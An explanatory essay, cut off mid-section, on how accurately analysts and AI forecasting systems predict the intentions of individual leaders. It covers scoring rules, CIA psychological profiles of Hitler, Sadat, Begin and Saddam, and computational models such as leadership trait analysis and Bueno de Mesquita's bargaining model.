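# How reliably machines predict the intentions of specific real people

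## What is predicted and how a prediction is scored

Governments, lawyers and businesses have long tried to predict what a particular person will do. Intelligence services write leader profiles, in which analysts assess the personality and likely conduct of a political leader they have never examined in person. Lawyers guess how a judge will rule, and negotiators guess what the other side will accept. Governments and others now put the same questions to AI systems. The task differs from forecasting an election or a price, where the quirks of many individuals partly cancel out, because the outcome depends on one person, whose mind the forecaster usually cannot access. How far to trust a prediction depends first on exactly what is being predicted, and then on whether later events can show the prediction to be right or wrong.

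### Intention, decision and outcome

On Friday, 31 July 2026, many governments had reason to ask whether Donald Trump would attack Iran again. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February, and every pause since then had broken down. That Friday Trump said he was "losing faith" in a peace deal and threatened to hit Iran "very hard", according to Euronews' *Trump to cancel strikes on Iran as 'perimeters of a deal' agreed* (2026). On Saturday he announced that he had cancelled the attack. On 30 August American forces struck Iran, and their command called the strike a "limited, precise action", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump vows to hit Iran 'hard' as fighting resumes after month-long lull*.

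The question combines three separate ones: whether Trump had settled on an attack as of 31 July (intention), whether he would give the order by a stated date (decision), and whether American forces would strike Iran by that date (outcome). The answers can differ. An order can be issued and fail, and a local commander with standing authority can strike without a new order from the president. The answer to the outcome question also depends on the deadline. It resolves to "no" with a deadline of 15 August and "yes" with a deadline of 31 August, though Trump's state of mind on 31 July is the same in both cases.

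Forecasts can be scored only on decisions and outcomes, because a scorer cannot check an intention directly. A decision leaves a record, such as a signature, a vote or an order, and an outcome can be observed in whether there is damage. Suppose an adviser had said on the Friday, "He means to do it." Saturday's cancellation would not show whether the adviser was right, because it fits equally well with a real plan that was dropped after mediators made an offer and with a threat that Trump never meant to carry out. The practical solution is to treat intention as what a person has settled on doing, and to score any forecast about it on what the person then does.

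That solution has a drawback, because a person can have a real plan and still drop it. Lidman (2026), in *Trump frequently announces he's halting strikes in Iran. But they keep happening*, lists dated examples for the Associated Press. On 18 May Trump held off on a major planned strike because "serious negotiations" were under way, but by 27 May the strikes were back on. On 11 June he promised an attack that night and called it off a few hours later. A ceasefire he extended indefinitely on 21 April lasted until 8 May. Most intentions of this kind are conditional, and sometimes the person states the condition, as when Trump made the cancellation of 1 August "subject to being able to rapidly make a DEAL".

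The chance that a leader intends to attack can be very different from the chance of an attack, which matters to someone who has to act. Suppose an adviser is 70% sure that a leader has decided to attack, leaders in this position carry out half of such plans before the deadline, and there is a 10% chance of an attack even if the leader has no such plan today. The chance of an attack is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%. A listener who takes 70% as the chance of an attack overestimates it by nearly a factor of two, even though the adviser made no mistake about the leader's intention.

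### Two ways of asking a machine

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. It can answer a question or write a number when asked for a probability. People use these models to make predictions about individuals in two different ways.

Another way is to use a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a given person would. The user describes the leader and the situation, and the model replies in character with a choice. A single reply has no probability attached, like the adviser's "he means to do it". *Decoding the Human Factor* (Yellin, Ezra and colleagues, 2026) criticizes persona prompts for "identity drift", in which the model slips out of character, and for improving little when the person is described in more detail. The researchers work for OMGene AI Lab, which promotes its own model as the remedy, so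 they have an interest in finding these faults.

A forecasting system searches for outside evidence about a person, reasons about it and produces a probability, usually several times over. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one such system and calls its search pipeline arguably the most important component. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes a rebuilt version in which ten agents (copies of a model that can run their own searches) each search up to six times and commit to a forecast. A supervisor then reads all ten, looks for where they disagree and runs up to three more searches. It replaces the average of the ten with its own number only when its confidence is high. The same paper also reconstructs a simpler system from the company xAI, which takes the arithmetic mean of eight independent forecasts. Averaging reduces the random error of individual runs, but it does not correct an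 error that every run shares, for instance because all eight read the same mistaken report.

Some designers also fix the order of the reasoning. The instructions in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tell a model to begin with a baseline probability, to list the independent factors that the baseline leaves out, and to multiply the odds by a number for each factor. With a baseline of 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. A factor that doubles them gives 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. (The multiplication is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence.)

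### Scoring a probability

Counting right and wrong answers throws away most of what a forecaster has offered. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, point out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 are the same yes/no call with very different confidence. The usual remedy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

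$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who always states 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The squaring has a purpose. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score works out, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show, to

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is smallest when $p$ equals $q$, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating or hedging. The second term remains even for someone who knows the true chance exactly.

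Now take an official who vetoes 20% of the bills that arrive for signature. That 20% is the base rate: how often an event of this kind happens in comparable cases, before anyone considers the particulars of this one. Someone who always says "no veto" is right 80% of the time and knows nothing about any bill. Someone who always states 20% is right exactly as often, and gets a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Any forecaster worth consulting has to beat that number. The skill score measures by how much:

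$$\text{Skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the forecaster}}{\text{Brier score of always stating the base rate}}$$

A forecaster who scores 0.12 has a skill score of 1 − 0.12/0.16, or 25%.

A forecaster might pick out 20 of 100 bills as risky and give each a 60% chance of a veto, and give the other 80 a 10% chance. If the official then vetoes 12 of the risky bills and 8 of the rest, the forecaster has good calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, because 60% of the first group and 10% of the second were vetoed. The forecaster also has some discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster who gave every bill a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated too, since 20 of the 100 were vetoed, but would have no discrimination.

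The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how the Brier score splits into these parts. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group $k$ holds $n_k$ forecasts, with average stated probability $\bar p_k$ and observed frequency $\bar o_k$, and $\bar o$ is the overall base rate. Then, up to small rounding within groups,

$$\text{Brier score} = \bar o(1-\bar o) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k-\bar o_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2$$

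The first term depends only on the questions. The second is calibration error, which raises the score, and the third is discrimination, which lowers it. (Statisticians call them reliability and resolution.) Applied to the same 100 bills, the formula separates four forecasters whom a count of right answers would barely tell apart:

| Forecaster | Right as a yes/no call | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Skill score |
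|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 0% ("no veto") | 80% | 0.040 | 0 | 0.200 | −25% |
| Always states 20% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0% |
| States 60% for the 20 risky bills, 10% for the rest | 84% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 25% |
| States 90% for the 20 risky bills, 0% for the rest | 84% | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.146 | 9% |

The last forecaster picks out the same risky bills as the one above and has as much information about the official. Overconfidence alone reduces its skill by nearly two thirds. This overconfidence would also hurt a client more than the table suggests, because the official vetoes 8 of the 80 bills that the forecaster gives zero risk of a veto.

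Raw Brier scores are misleading unless they are compared with the score for always stating the base rate. Li and colleagues gave four Claude models from late 2025 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and did not let the models search. On recent questions, the models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, but always stating the base rate scored 0.216, so the models' skill scores, which measure improvement over the base rate, were only about 11% to 15%.

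Some results use the Brier Index, proposed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds. The index is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Perfect forecasts score 100%, and always predicting 50% scores 50%. In the veto example, the base rate scores 60% and the skilled forecaster about 65%, so the improvement looks smaller than it does as a 25% skill score. According to the paper, the index, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. That is a safe assumption over a large number of forecasts, but the index for a single forecast depends on the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by rounding to 0% or 100%.

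### One person, few decisions

All of these measures are averages, and one person rarely provides enough decisions to average over. If an adviser gives an attack a 70% chance and no attack comes, the forecast may still have been right, because it left a 30% chance of no attack. Even ten events are too few to reliably tell a good forecaster from a poor one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to ten separate decisions will see five or fewer of them happen about 15% of the time. A poor forecaster, whose "70%" events happen only half the time, will see seven or more happen about 17% of the time.

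Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many forecasts it takes to show that a forecaster can beat the price on a prediction market. If the forecaster typically departs from the market by 15 percentage points, detecting a true advantage of 0.02 in Brier score four times out of five takes about 350 forecasts. An advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400, and one of 0.05 takes 56. By the same reasoning, detecting the skilled veto forecaster's advantage of 0.04 over the base rate would take roughly 130 bills. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of eleven analyses, the developers of AIA Forecaster ran it on 64 live market questions in August 2025 and acknowledged that 64 were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

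The record on Trump and Iran is unusually rich, yet Lidman lists just eight turns between 7 April and 1 August. At that pace, 350 would take about fourteen years. The formula also assumes independent trials of one thing, but each turn followed from the last, within one war, against an opponent who was also learning. Even the base rate is hard to state. ABC News' *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (2026) counts seven threats that he did not carry out, but calculating a rate also requires the number that he did carry out and a rule for what counts as a threat. Counting by threats, by weeks of war or by expired deadlines would give three different rates, and nothing in the record shows which is right.

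When an adviser, human or machine, claims to be calibrated about a particular leader, the claim nearly always rests on a record of forecasts about other people and other events, which may not carry over. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 100 events a 70% chance, and 70 of them happened, which is perfect calibration. Ninety of the forecasts concerned ordinary officials, and 67 of those events happened. The other ten concerned one erratic leader, and only 3 happened. If that leader is the one the client cares about, the forecaster's 70% forecasts have come true only 30% of the time where it matters. With only ten cases, even a gap that large might go unnoticed for years.

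### What each kind of evidence can answer

Judges are the main exception to this shortage. A judge on a busy court casts hundreds of votes, which take much the same form and are on the public record. Researchers can therefore use these votes to check whether a forecaster is calibrated about a named person, at least one who decides often, in public and within rules.

Nothing comparable exists for heads of state. The evidence on them includes case histories of leader profiles, which show what analysts told a government before a crisis or negotiation and how the leader then behaved. There are only a handful of these cases, mostly famous ones, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Computational models of leaders, and experiments in which people or machines play a leader, can test whether an explicit method picks the choice the leader actually made. Forecasting tournaments include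 enough predictions to measure how well calibrated machines and people are about events in general, but few of those events depend on one person's choice. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting, draws its questions from prediction markets and from databases such as those of armed conflicts, economic series and share prices.

Experiments with digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person, test whether a machine can reproduce that person's own answers. The person is usually a cooperative volunteer, unlike a foreign leader. Experiments on judgment test for the errors that advisers make about rare events and about their own confidence, and experiments on deception measure how much accuracy remains when the other party has a reason to mislead. Reports of real use describe who already asks machines about people's intentions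 and what they do with the answers, but seldom include anything that can be scored.

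## Case histories: psychological profiles of foreign leaders

Governments ordered predictions about individual foreign leaders long before computers could help make them. In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime predecessor of the CIA, asked a psychoanalyst to predict what Adolf Hitler would do if the war went against him. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post, who joined the CIA in 1965, later built a permanent unit there for the same kind of work. Few of its profiles are public, but those few have persuaded many people that profiling works.

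### How analysts build a profile

Analysts start with material they can collect without meeting the leader. Post (1979), in *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit*, lists classified reports, biographies, and press and television profiles, and says analysts asked officers abroad to fill the gaps. He most valued interviews with people who had dealt with the leader in person, because official reports focused on current politics and left out how the leader thought and bargained. In the Washingtonian interview *The Mind of a Leader*, Post estimated that 90 to 95 percent of his assessment work at the CIA came from open sources. In The Cipher Brief's *Profiling Leaders From Afar, To Anticipate the World’s Next Moves* (2024), a former CIA analyst of Afghan leaders puts more weight on intercepted communications and human sources, particularly for closed societies.

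The analysts then assemble a life history and look for a pattern across the leader's whole career. Post paid special attention to first successes and first failures, reasoning that a leader will avoid whatever once scarred him. He also asked how quickly the leader decides, and whether the people around him dare to disagree. Earlier crises show how the leader behaves under stress. In March 1975, for example, Saddam Hussein conceded half of a disputed waterway to Iran so that Iran would stop supplying Kurdish rebels. *Saddam is Iraq* (Post and Baram, 2002) cites this as evidence that he could retreat when a policy was failing. The finished profile describes what this type of person will tend to do in a given type of situation.

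### Hitler, 1943

Walter Langer, the OSS's psychoanalyst, had eight months to profile Hitler. According to Stein's *Background to A Psychologial Profile of Adolph Hitler by Walter C Langer*, Langer and his researchers interviewed people in the United States and Canada who had known Hitler, and collected more than 11,000 pages of extracts. The analysts agreed early on that Hitler was probably a "neurotic psychopath", then treated reports that fitted this diagnosis as more likely to be reliable than those that did not. This procedure partly guarantees its own result, because it discounts evidence for contradicting the diagnosis. In his preface to *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler*, Langer calls the material "extremely scant and spotty" and explains that he filled gaps from his clinical experience with similar people.

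His closing section, which PHDN's *Hitler's Probable Behavior in the Future* reproduces, lists eight ways in which Hitler's career might end.

| Possible end | Langer's assessment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Natural death | "only a remote possibility" | No |
| Refuge in a neutral country | "extremely unlikely" | No |
| Death in battle | "a real possibility" | No, though German radio announced it |
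| Assassination | "a possibility" | Officers tried on 20 July 1944 and failed |
| Insanity | Possible, less so with age | No collapse that removed him |
| Seizure by the German military | "unlikely" | The same officers attempted a coup and failed |
| Capture by the Allies | "the most unlikely possibility of all" | No |
| Suicide | "the most plausible outcome" | Yes, on 30 April 1945 |

Langer deserves credit for ranking suicide as the "most plausible" of eight possible outcomes for Hitler more than a year before it happened, but later accounts have exaggerated his prediction. The CIA's *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer* credits him with predicting that Hitler would kill himself "just before the German surrender". Langer gave no such date, and he didn't say how likely suicide was. His Brier score for the suicide would be an excellent 0.04 if "most plausible" meant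 80%, but 0.49 if it meant 30%, which is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored.

The remaining predictions were mixed. Langer was broadly right that Hitler would appear in public less and have more frequent rages. He thought Hitler would probably seek solace in the Eagle's Nest, his mountain retreat near Berchtesgaden, and might finally lock himself in there, but Hitler died in a bunker in Berlin. Langer also called the possibility that the military would depose Hitler and set up a government to sue for peace "extremely remote". The July 1944 plot failed, so he was right about the outcome, but he had badly misjudged how willing some German officers were to try.

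Tsao (2021), in *In Memoriam*, a tribute by the head of the CIA center that covers psychological analysis, recalls that whenever an autocrat is cornered, somebody asks whether he will "do a Hitler". Tsao answers that this is "a rare outcome". An analyst who expected suicide because Langer had correctly predicted Hitler's would therefore have been wrong about most of the later cases.

### Begin and Sadat, 1978

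In August 1978 President Jimmy Carter asked the CIA to have him "steeped in the personalities" of the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, and the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, whom he was about to host at Camp David. Post's unit updated its studies of the two men and added a paper on how their styles would clash. Carter said he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles after spending thirteen days with both leaders.

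The study of Sadat has the best claim to foresight. In April 1977 Post's unit described a man who saw himself as a grand strategist, often overrode his advisers to take bold initiatives, and would make tactical concessions if he thought his larger goals were safe. Seven months later Sadat flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Israeli parliament. The unit had not predicted the trip, but its earlier description fits it well. Sadat's boldness was already evident without a psychiatric study, though. He had launched a surprise war in 1973, and a short biographical note from August 1976, reproduced in the CIA's *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords*, mentions his courageous and dramatic decisions.

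The profilers' work on Begin is harder to count as a success. Their first study, in July 1977, left open whether a man who had spent his political life in opposition could compromise, which was what Carter needed to know. The 1978 update stressed a growing "oppositionism and rigidity". Begin then signed the accords, and six months later a peace treaty. Post explained afterwards that the special circumstances of Camp David had temporarily narrowed the differences between the two leaders. That may well be true, but an analyst can offer a similar explanation after any surprise. The CIA's other analysts did not foresee the agreement either. According to the CIA, they expected the summit to produce statements that each leader could later cite in his own favor.

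Carter's praise is good evidence that the profiles described Sadat and Begin well, since few outsiders ever observed them so closely. But he had read the descriptions beforehand and was thanking the agency after a triumph. The profiles also contained useful advice. Post told Washingtonian that the comparison of the two men mattered most: Sadat thought in broad strokes and Begin in legal detail, so Carter should act as go-between and limit their time together. Carter brought them together at first, but the meetings went badly, and he negotiated with each man separately for most of the summit. Again, people other than psychiatrists had seen the problem. At a CIA dinner that spring, one senior official had suggested that the two should never be in the same room.

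A profile can also fail because it is about the wrong person. On a Friday in the spring of 1977, Carter asked for a study of Shimon Peres by Monday. Nearly everyone expected Peres to become Israel's next prime minister, but Begin won the election while the unit was still working on its first draft.

### Saddam Hussein, 1990

Post (1990) presented *Explaining Saddam* to Congress in December, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait and weeks before a United Nations deadline for its withdrawal. He argued that Saddam was a "judicious political calculator" rather than a madman. Saddam's highest priority was to survive in power with his dignity intact, and he had reversed course before when he miscalculated. Post expected him to leave Kuwait only if he believed he could keep his power and honor, and only if a credible threat of force put them at risk. If cornered, Post warned, Saddam might use every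 weapon he had.

Saddam did not withdraw from Kuwait by the deadline of 15 January 1991. By 26 February, as allied troops entered Kuwait City, he was making what Frontline's *The Mind of Hussein* (1991) called "last ditch efforts to withdraw with honor", which the allies rejected. He stayed in power for another twelve years.

Post was right that Saddam would put survival first. The Soviet envoy Yevgeny Primakov, among others, had suggested that Saddam would rather be a martyr than yield, but Post firmly disagreed. When American soldiers found Saddam hiding in a hole in December 2003, he gave himself up alive. Post also expected Saddam to go on exploiting his foreign hostages, but within days, on 6 December 1990, Saddam announced that he would free them all. Post's warning about weapons is difficult to judge. Iraq fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia but did not use its chemical weapons.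 Post may have been wrong, or Saddam may never have felt cornered enough to use them.

The central prediction has the same problem. Only Saddam knew whether he believed that he could withdraw with honor, so others could infer it only from whether he left Kuwait. He stayed, so he evidently did not believe it. Post gave no probability for either possibility, yet an official in December 1990 needed to know how likely the threat of force was to work by itself. Post thought that Saddam had "almost certainly" received the message, which would have encouraged a hopeful reader. In the Los Angeles Times' *So Many Experts, So Little to Say on Hussein's Brain*, a television critic found Post far more credible than the other experts on air, but noted that the White House, which Post was advising, still seemed unable to predict what Saddam would do.

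According to *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), Saddam had a theory about the end of the Cold War that the psychological portrait left out. He expected Japan, Germany and others to restore a global balance of power within five years, and thought that in the meantime the United States would be tempted to seize the Gulf oil on which those rivals would depend. Post had attributed Saddam's talk of foreign plots to a "paranoid mindset". Both accounts can be true, but an adviser who knew about the theory would have had a better idea of how Saddam might interpret an American troop movement.

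Post and Baram reissued the profile in November 2002 with more detail about Saddam's childhood. In this version, his father and brother died before his birth, his mother tried to abort him and kill herself, and his stepfather abused him. The 1990 statement, as PBS published it, doesn't mention the attempted abortion, the suicide attempt or the abuse. The conclusions hardly changed, and whole passages are the same almost word for word. The childhood may help explain Saddam, but it evidently had little to do with the forecast, which was the same without it. Post and Baram also assumed that Saddam was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion of 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that he had given up the programs years before.

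As that invasion approached, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline *To Back Down Would Not Fit Hussein's Profile*. In 1990 his profile had emphasized that he could back down. The two readings are compatible, because the demand in 2003 was that he give up power. But they show how much a prediction depends on the person who applies a profile to a new situation.

### The claim that Putin has Asperger's syndrome

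In February 2015 USA Today revealed a 2008 study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank. In it, Brenda Connors of the US Naval War College analyzed video of Vladimir Putin's movements and concluded that he had Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism, and that it affected all of his decisions. She conceded that nobody could prove this without scanning his brain, but a scan could not prove it either, because clinicians diagnose autism from behavior and developmental history. Stephen Porges, a scientist she cited in support, told the newspaper that he would not go so far as to say Asperger's. The Pentagon said that the study had never reached the defense secretary.

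There are also more general objections to diagnosing leaders at a distance. *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* (Dekleva, 2018), written by a psychiatrist who profiles leaders, cites his colleague Allen Frances's view that most diagnoses of world leaders lack validity. Nobody has examined the leader, who usually shows none of the distress or impairment that would justify a diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater Rule forbids its members to offer such diagnoses in public. Even a correct diagnosis would do little to help predict a leader's actions. Many people have Asperger's syndrome, and an adviser who knew that Russia's president had it could not infer from it whether he would invade a neighbor.

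### Hits, misses and hindsight

Langer, Post and the CIA unit wrote their main assessments before the events, unlike Post's remark, reported by the student newspaper The GW Hatchet after Saddam's execution, that Saddam's defiance in captivity had been no surprise. But writing a prediction in advance is not enough if its wording lets many different events count as a success. Post's unit once wrote that René Barrientos, the president of Bolivia, would probably "burn himself out before his time". Barrientos soon died when the helicopter he was flying hit a power line. Post tells the story half in jest, in a list of leaders who fell or died around the time his unit was studying them, but a more solemn writer could have counted it as a successful prediction.

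The cases the public sees may also be unrepresentative. Post told The GW Hatchet (2003) that almost all of his work was classified and that Camp David, which he considered the high point of his career, was one of the only studies he could discuss. If a unit writes 200 profiles and one in twenty comes strikingly true by luck, it will have ten impressive stories without any skill. Tsao recalls in a tribute that Post's colleague Laurence Cove foresaw "on at least one occasion" that a negotiation would probably be futile, but a tribute would not be expected to list the times Cove was wrong. Dekleva acknowledges that some of Post's predictions failed, without saying which or how many, and adds that nobody has rigorously tested the results of this kind of work.

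It is also unclear how much the specialists added. Langer's first reason for expecting Hitler's suicide was that Hitler had often threatened it, and anyone could have taken those threats at face value. Post's main judgment on Begin was that the Holocaust obsessed him. In Brookings' *Jerrold Post*, a former colleague calls this "both self-evident and provocative", and recalls that Begin raised the subject in every conversation with American officials. Post's favorite category was narcissism, but he told Washingtonian that without the strongly narcissistic politicians, the ranks of world leaders would be "perilously impoverished". If so, calling a leader a narcissist does little to distinguish him from other leaders, and a forecast based on the label will have little discrimination.

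Researchers have at least tested criminal profilers, who infer an unknown offender's characteristics from the crime, against other groups. *Preliminary Investigation of Profiling Tools and Methods* (Sullivan-Kwantes, Lam and colleagues, 2011), a review for the Canadian military, describes a 1990 study that compared profilers with detectives, clinical psychologists and students. The profilers did better than the other groups on a sexual assault case but scored lowest on a murder case. Leader profilers work with a known person and far more material, so the result may not apply to them, but it is a good reason to test them the same way.

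### The practitioners' reply

Profilers answer that critics are testing the wrong thing. "We still can never predict precisely, only identify patterns," Post told Washingtonian, and Dekleva writes that Post put more emphasis on understanding a leader in ways that might help in negotiations. The Camp David talks support this view. Carter needed to know that Begin would fight over single words and that Sadat would be impatient with such detail, rather than the probability that Begin would sign. He could also correct his picture of both men every day as he negotiated with them.

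The reply is weaker outside negotiations. A president deciding whether to start a war doesn't get the thirteen days of feedback that Camp David provided, and has to use the profile to predict what the leader will do. Practitioners have encouraged this use. Post told Congress that it was dangerous to think Saddam unpredictable "when in fact he is not", and Tsao writes that Post wanted readers to learn from profiles what behavior to anticipate. It is also hard to show that a profile helps in negotiation, since nobody can know how Camp David would have gone without one. Dekleva considers the influence of profiles on policy impossible to measure, and notes that senior officials may learn more from meeting a leader than from any profile.

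Sullivan-Kwantes and colleagues, who surveyed the public literature to help the Canadian forces decide whether to invest in profiling, found "no ideal methods" for profiling leaders. They thought a portrait of the whole person, in Post's manner, could in principle anticipate a leader's reactions to many kinds of events. But they considered it "difficult, if not impossible, to validate", because key events happen only once, each has several plausible causes, and controlled experiments are impossible. They advised the military to look for better evidence before spending money. As an alternative, they describe scoring many leaders on the same few traits, such as the need for power or achievement, using fixed rules for coding what the leaders say. This method is supported by research data and relies less on the analyst's judgment, but it can predict only decisions that depend on those traits.

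## Computed models of leaders and role-playing experiments

A portrait in Post's style depends on the judgment of its writer and its user. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to replace that judgment with a procedure. Some score leaders' words by fixed rules, the alternative that Sullivan-Kwantes and colleagues described to the Canadian military. Others compute the result of a political contest from a few numbers, or have people act the contest out. These procedures give definite answers, so researchers can check them against what the leader or government did.

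### Scoring what leaders say

The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed leadership trait analysis on the assumption that the more often leaders use certain kinds of words, the more the ideas behind those words matter to them. A coder scores seven traits from 0 to 1 by counting such words in unscripted remarks, such as answers at a press conference. For conceptual complexity, the coder counts words that allow for doubt or variety, such as "possibly", and words that do not, such as "absolutely". The score is the first group's share of the total. The other six traits are belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, self-confidence, distrust of others, bias toward one's own group, and focus on tasks rather than relationships.

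The analyst then compares each score with the average for other leaders and combines the results to identify a leadership style. High scores for need for power and belief in control, for example, suggest a leader who challenges constraints. Kesgin's *Political Leadership and Foreign Policy in Post-Cold War Israel and Turkey* (2011) reports that Hermann, in a 2003 profile, classed Saddam Hussein as "expansionistic" because he scored high on nationalism, need for power, distrust and self-confidence.

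Operational code analysis measures a leader's beliefs about whether the political world is hostile, who controls events, and which tactics work. In the version that Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young introduced in 1998, a coder gives each verb a value of −3 (punishing), −2 (threatening), −1 (opposing), +1 (supporting), +2 (promising) or +3 (rewarding). The coder also records whether the speaker's side or somebody else is acting. If a prime minister says, "They attacked our ships, but we support the talks and promise aid to our neighbors," the coder records "attacked" as −3 for the other side, and "support" as +1 and "promise" as +2 for the prime minister's side.

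| Verb | Who acts | Category | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacked | Others | Punish | −3 |
| support | Self | Appeal or support | +1 |
| promise | Self | Promise | +2 |

The score for the leader's view of the political world is the cooperative share of the verbs describing other people's actions minus the hostile share. In this example, that is 0 − 1, or −1, the most hostile score possible. The same subtraction for the verbs describing the leader's own actions gives a strategy score of +1, the most cooperative possible. The score for belief in control over events is the share of all the verbs that describe the leader's actions, which is two out of three, or 0.67. A real profile uses the verbs in whole speeches, and software now does most of the coding.

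Fixed rules make the scores repeatable, but the results still depend heavily on which rules the coder uses. The average score for distrust was 0.41 among 87 heads of state whom Hermann's team coded by hand, and 0.12 among 51 leaders coded by software. A leader who scored 0.24 would be unusually trusting compared with the first group and extremely suspicious compared with the second. An earlier researcher who hand-coded four speeches by Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister, scored his belief in control at 0.72, while Kesgin, using software and more material, got 0.30. Different methods of analysis can also rank the same leader differently. Of seven Israeli prime ministers, Yitzhak Shamir had the lowest belief in control according to trait analysis and the highest according to operational code analysis.

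### Scores and behavior

Kesgin also tested whether the scores correlate with behavior, comparing monthly scores for Israel's prime ministers from late 1991 to 2009, about 215 months, with counts of Israel's cooperative and hostile acts and statements toward other countries. The seven traits together accounted for between 1.5% and 6.5% of the variation, depending on the type of event. This percentage works like a skill score, with the average month in place of the base rate. Only distrust was clearly linked to conflict. The operational code accounted for slightly more of the variation, 5% to 13%, but it used sixteen indices, and adding variables improves the fit even when they are useless. The standard correction for this reduces its best result to about 7%.

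Even these figures overstate how well the method forecasts, because Kesgin fitted the equations to the same months they were meant to explain. The direction of influence is also uncertain. A prime minister whose country is attacked will probably sound distrustful that month, and a public threat can raise both the distrust score and the count of hostile statements.

Many of the best-known profiles are similarly weak as evidence of prediction because they were published after the decisions they explain. A 2006 study traces Tony Blair's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq to his strong belief in control, high need for power and low conceptual complexity. Hermann published her profile of Saddam more than a decade after he invaded Kuwait. She also reported that her profiles of 21 leaders closely matched what journalists and former officials said about them, which is good evidence that the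 method describes people accurately. To show that it can also forecast their choices, someone would have to decide in advance which choice a given score implies, and then count the failures as well as the successes.

Hermann's earlier study of 45 heads of government, from 1980, is more useful to a forecaster because it suggests that personality matters most when a leader has little interest or training in foreign policy. But a leader's scores can change just when an adviser needs them. George W. Bush's score for his view of the political world averaged 0.51 in the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 0.21 in the six months after, so even a careful profile from that August would have been outdated by October.

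Ghostwriting is another problem, since leaders seldom write their own speeches. Hermann avoided it by using only spontaneous remarks, while most operational code researchers use speeches and assume that a leader who delivers the words has adopted them. That assumption is reasonable for measuring a government's policy, but less so for measuring one person's beliefs. Studies disagree about how much ghostwriting matters. One found that scripted and spontaneous remarks had the same conceptual complexity, while another, published the same year, found a difference.

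Shamir had a reputation as a hard-liner, yet he scored as having the friendliest view of the world and the most cooperative strategy of the seven prime ministers. His scores come from his last months in office, just after peace talks had opened in Madrid. They may reflect a side of him that his reputation concealed, or merely how a prime minister talks during peace talks. A language model playing a leader has the same limitation. It has learned about the leader largely from public statements and what other people wrote, so it may imitate the leader's next speech well but still predict the next decision poorly.

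### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita leaves personality almost entirely out of his forecasts. Since the early 1980s he has used a computer model that treats a political decision as a bargain among everyone who can influence it. Experts on the country supply three numbers for each actor: the actor's preferred position on a scale of possible outcomes, such as how many of its troops a government will withdraw from a disputed territory; the actor's potential influence; and how much the actor cares about this issue compared with others.

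| Actor | Position (0 = stay, 100 = leave) | Influence | Concern | Influence × concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 20 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Army | 40 | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Foreign ministry | 80 | 50 | 80% | 40 |

In the version he published in the 1980s and 1990s, a round begins with a contest between each pair of positions. Every actor backs the position nearer its own, with a force equal to the number in the last column multiplied by how much nearer that position is. If the army challenges the president, the army contributes 54 × 20 to its side and the foreign ministry adds 40 × 20, for a total of 1,880. The president has 60 × 20, or 1,200. The model calculates the army's chance of winning as 1,880 out of 3,080, or 61%.

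Each actor then weighs what it would gain by winning against what it would lose by failing, and makes a proposal to any rival it expects to gain by challenging. An actor that receives several credible proposals accepts the one that requires it to move least. The actors start the next round from their new positions, and the process stops when further rounds would gain them too little. The full model also adjusts for each actor's appetite for risk. In this example the army beats both others, so the forecast is close to 40.

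Feder, a CIA analyst, did more than anyone to establish the model's reputation. *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) cites his report that it was accurate 90% of the time in more than 1,200 tests. But Feder's 1995 account, *Factions and Policon*, put the accuracy of the CIA's conventional forecasts at about 90% too. The model's advantage was that its forecasts were more detailed. Feder told the Hoover Institution that the agency's analyses were vague even when they were right, and compared the two methods to archers who both hit the target. According to *Can Game Theory Predict When Iran Will Get the Bomb?* (2009), a New York Times Magazine profile, the model hit the bull's-eye twice as often as the analysts.

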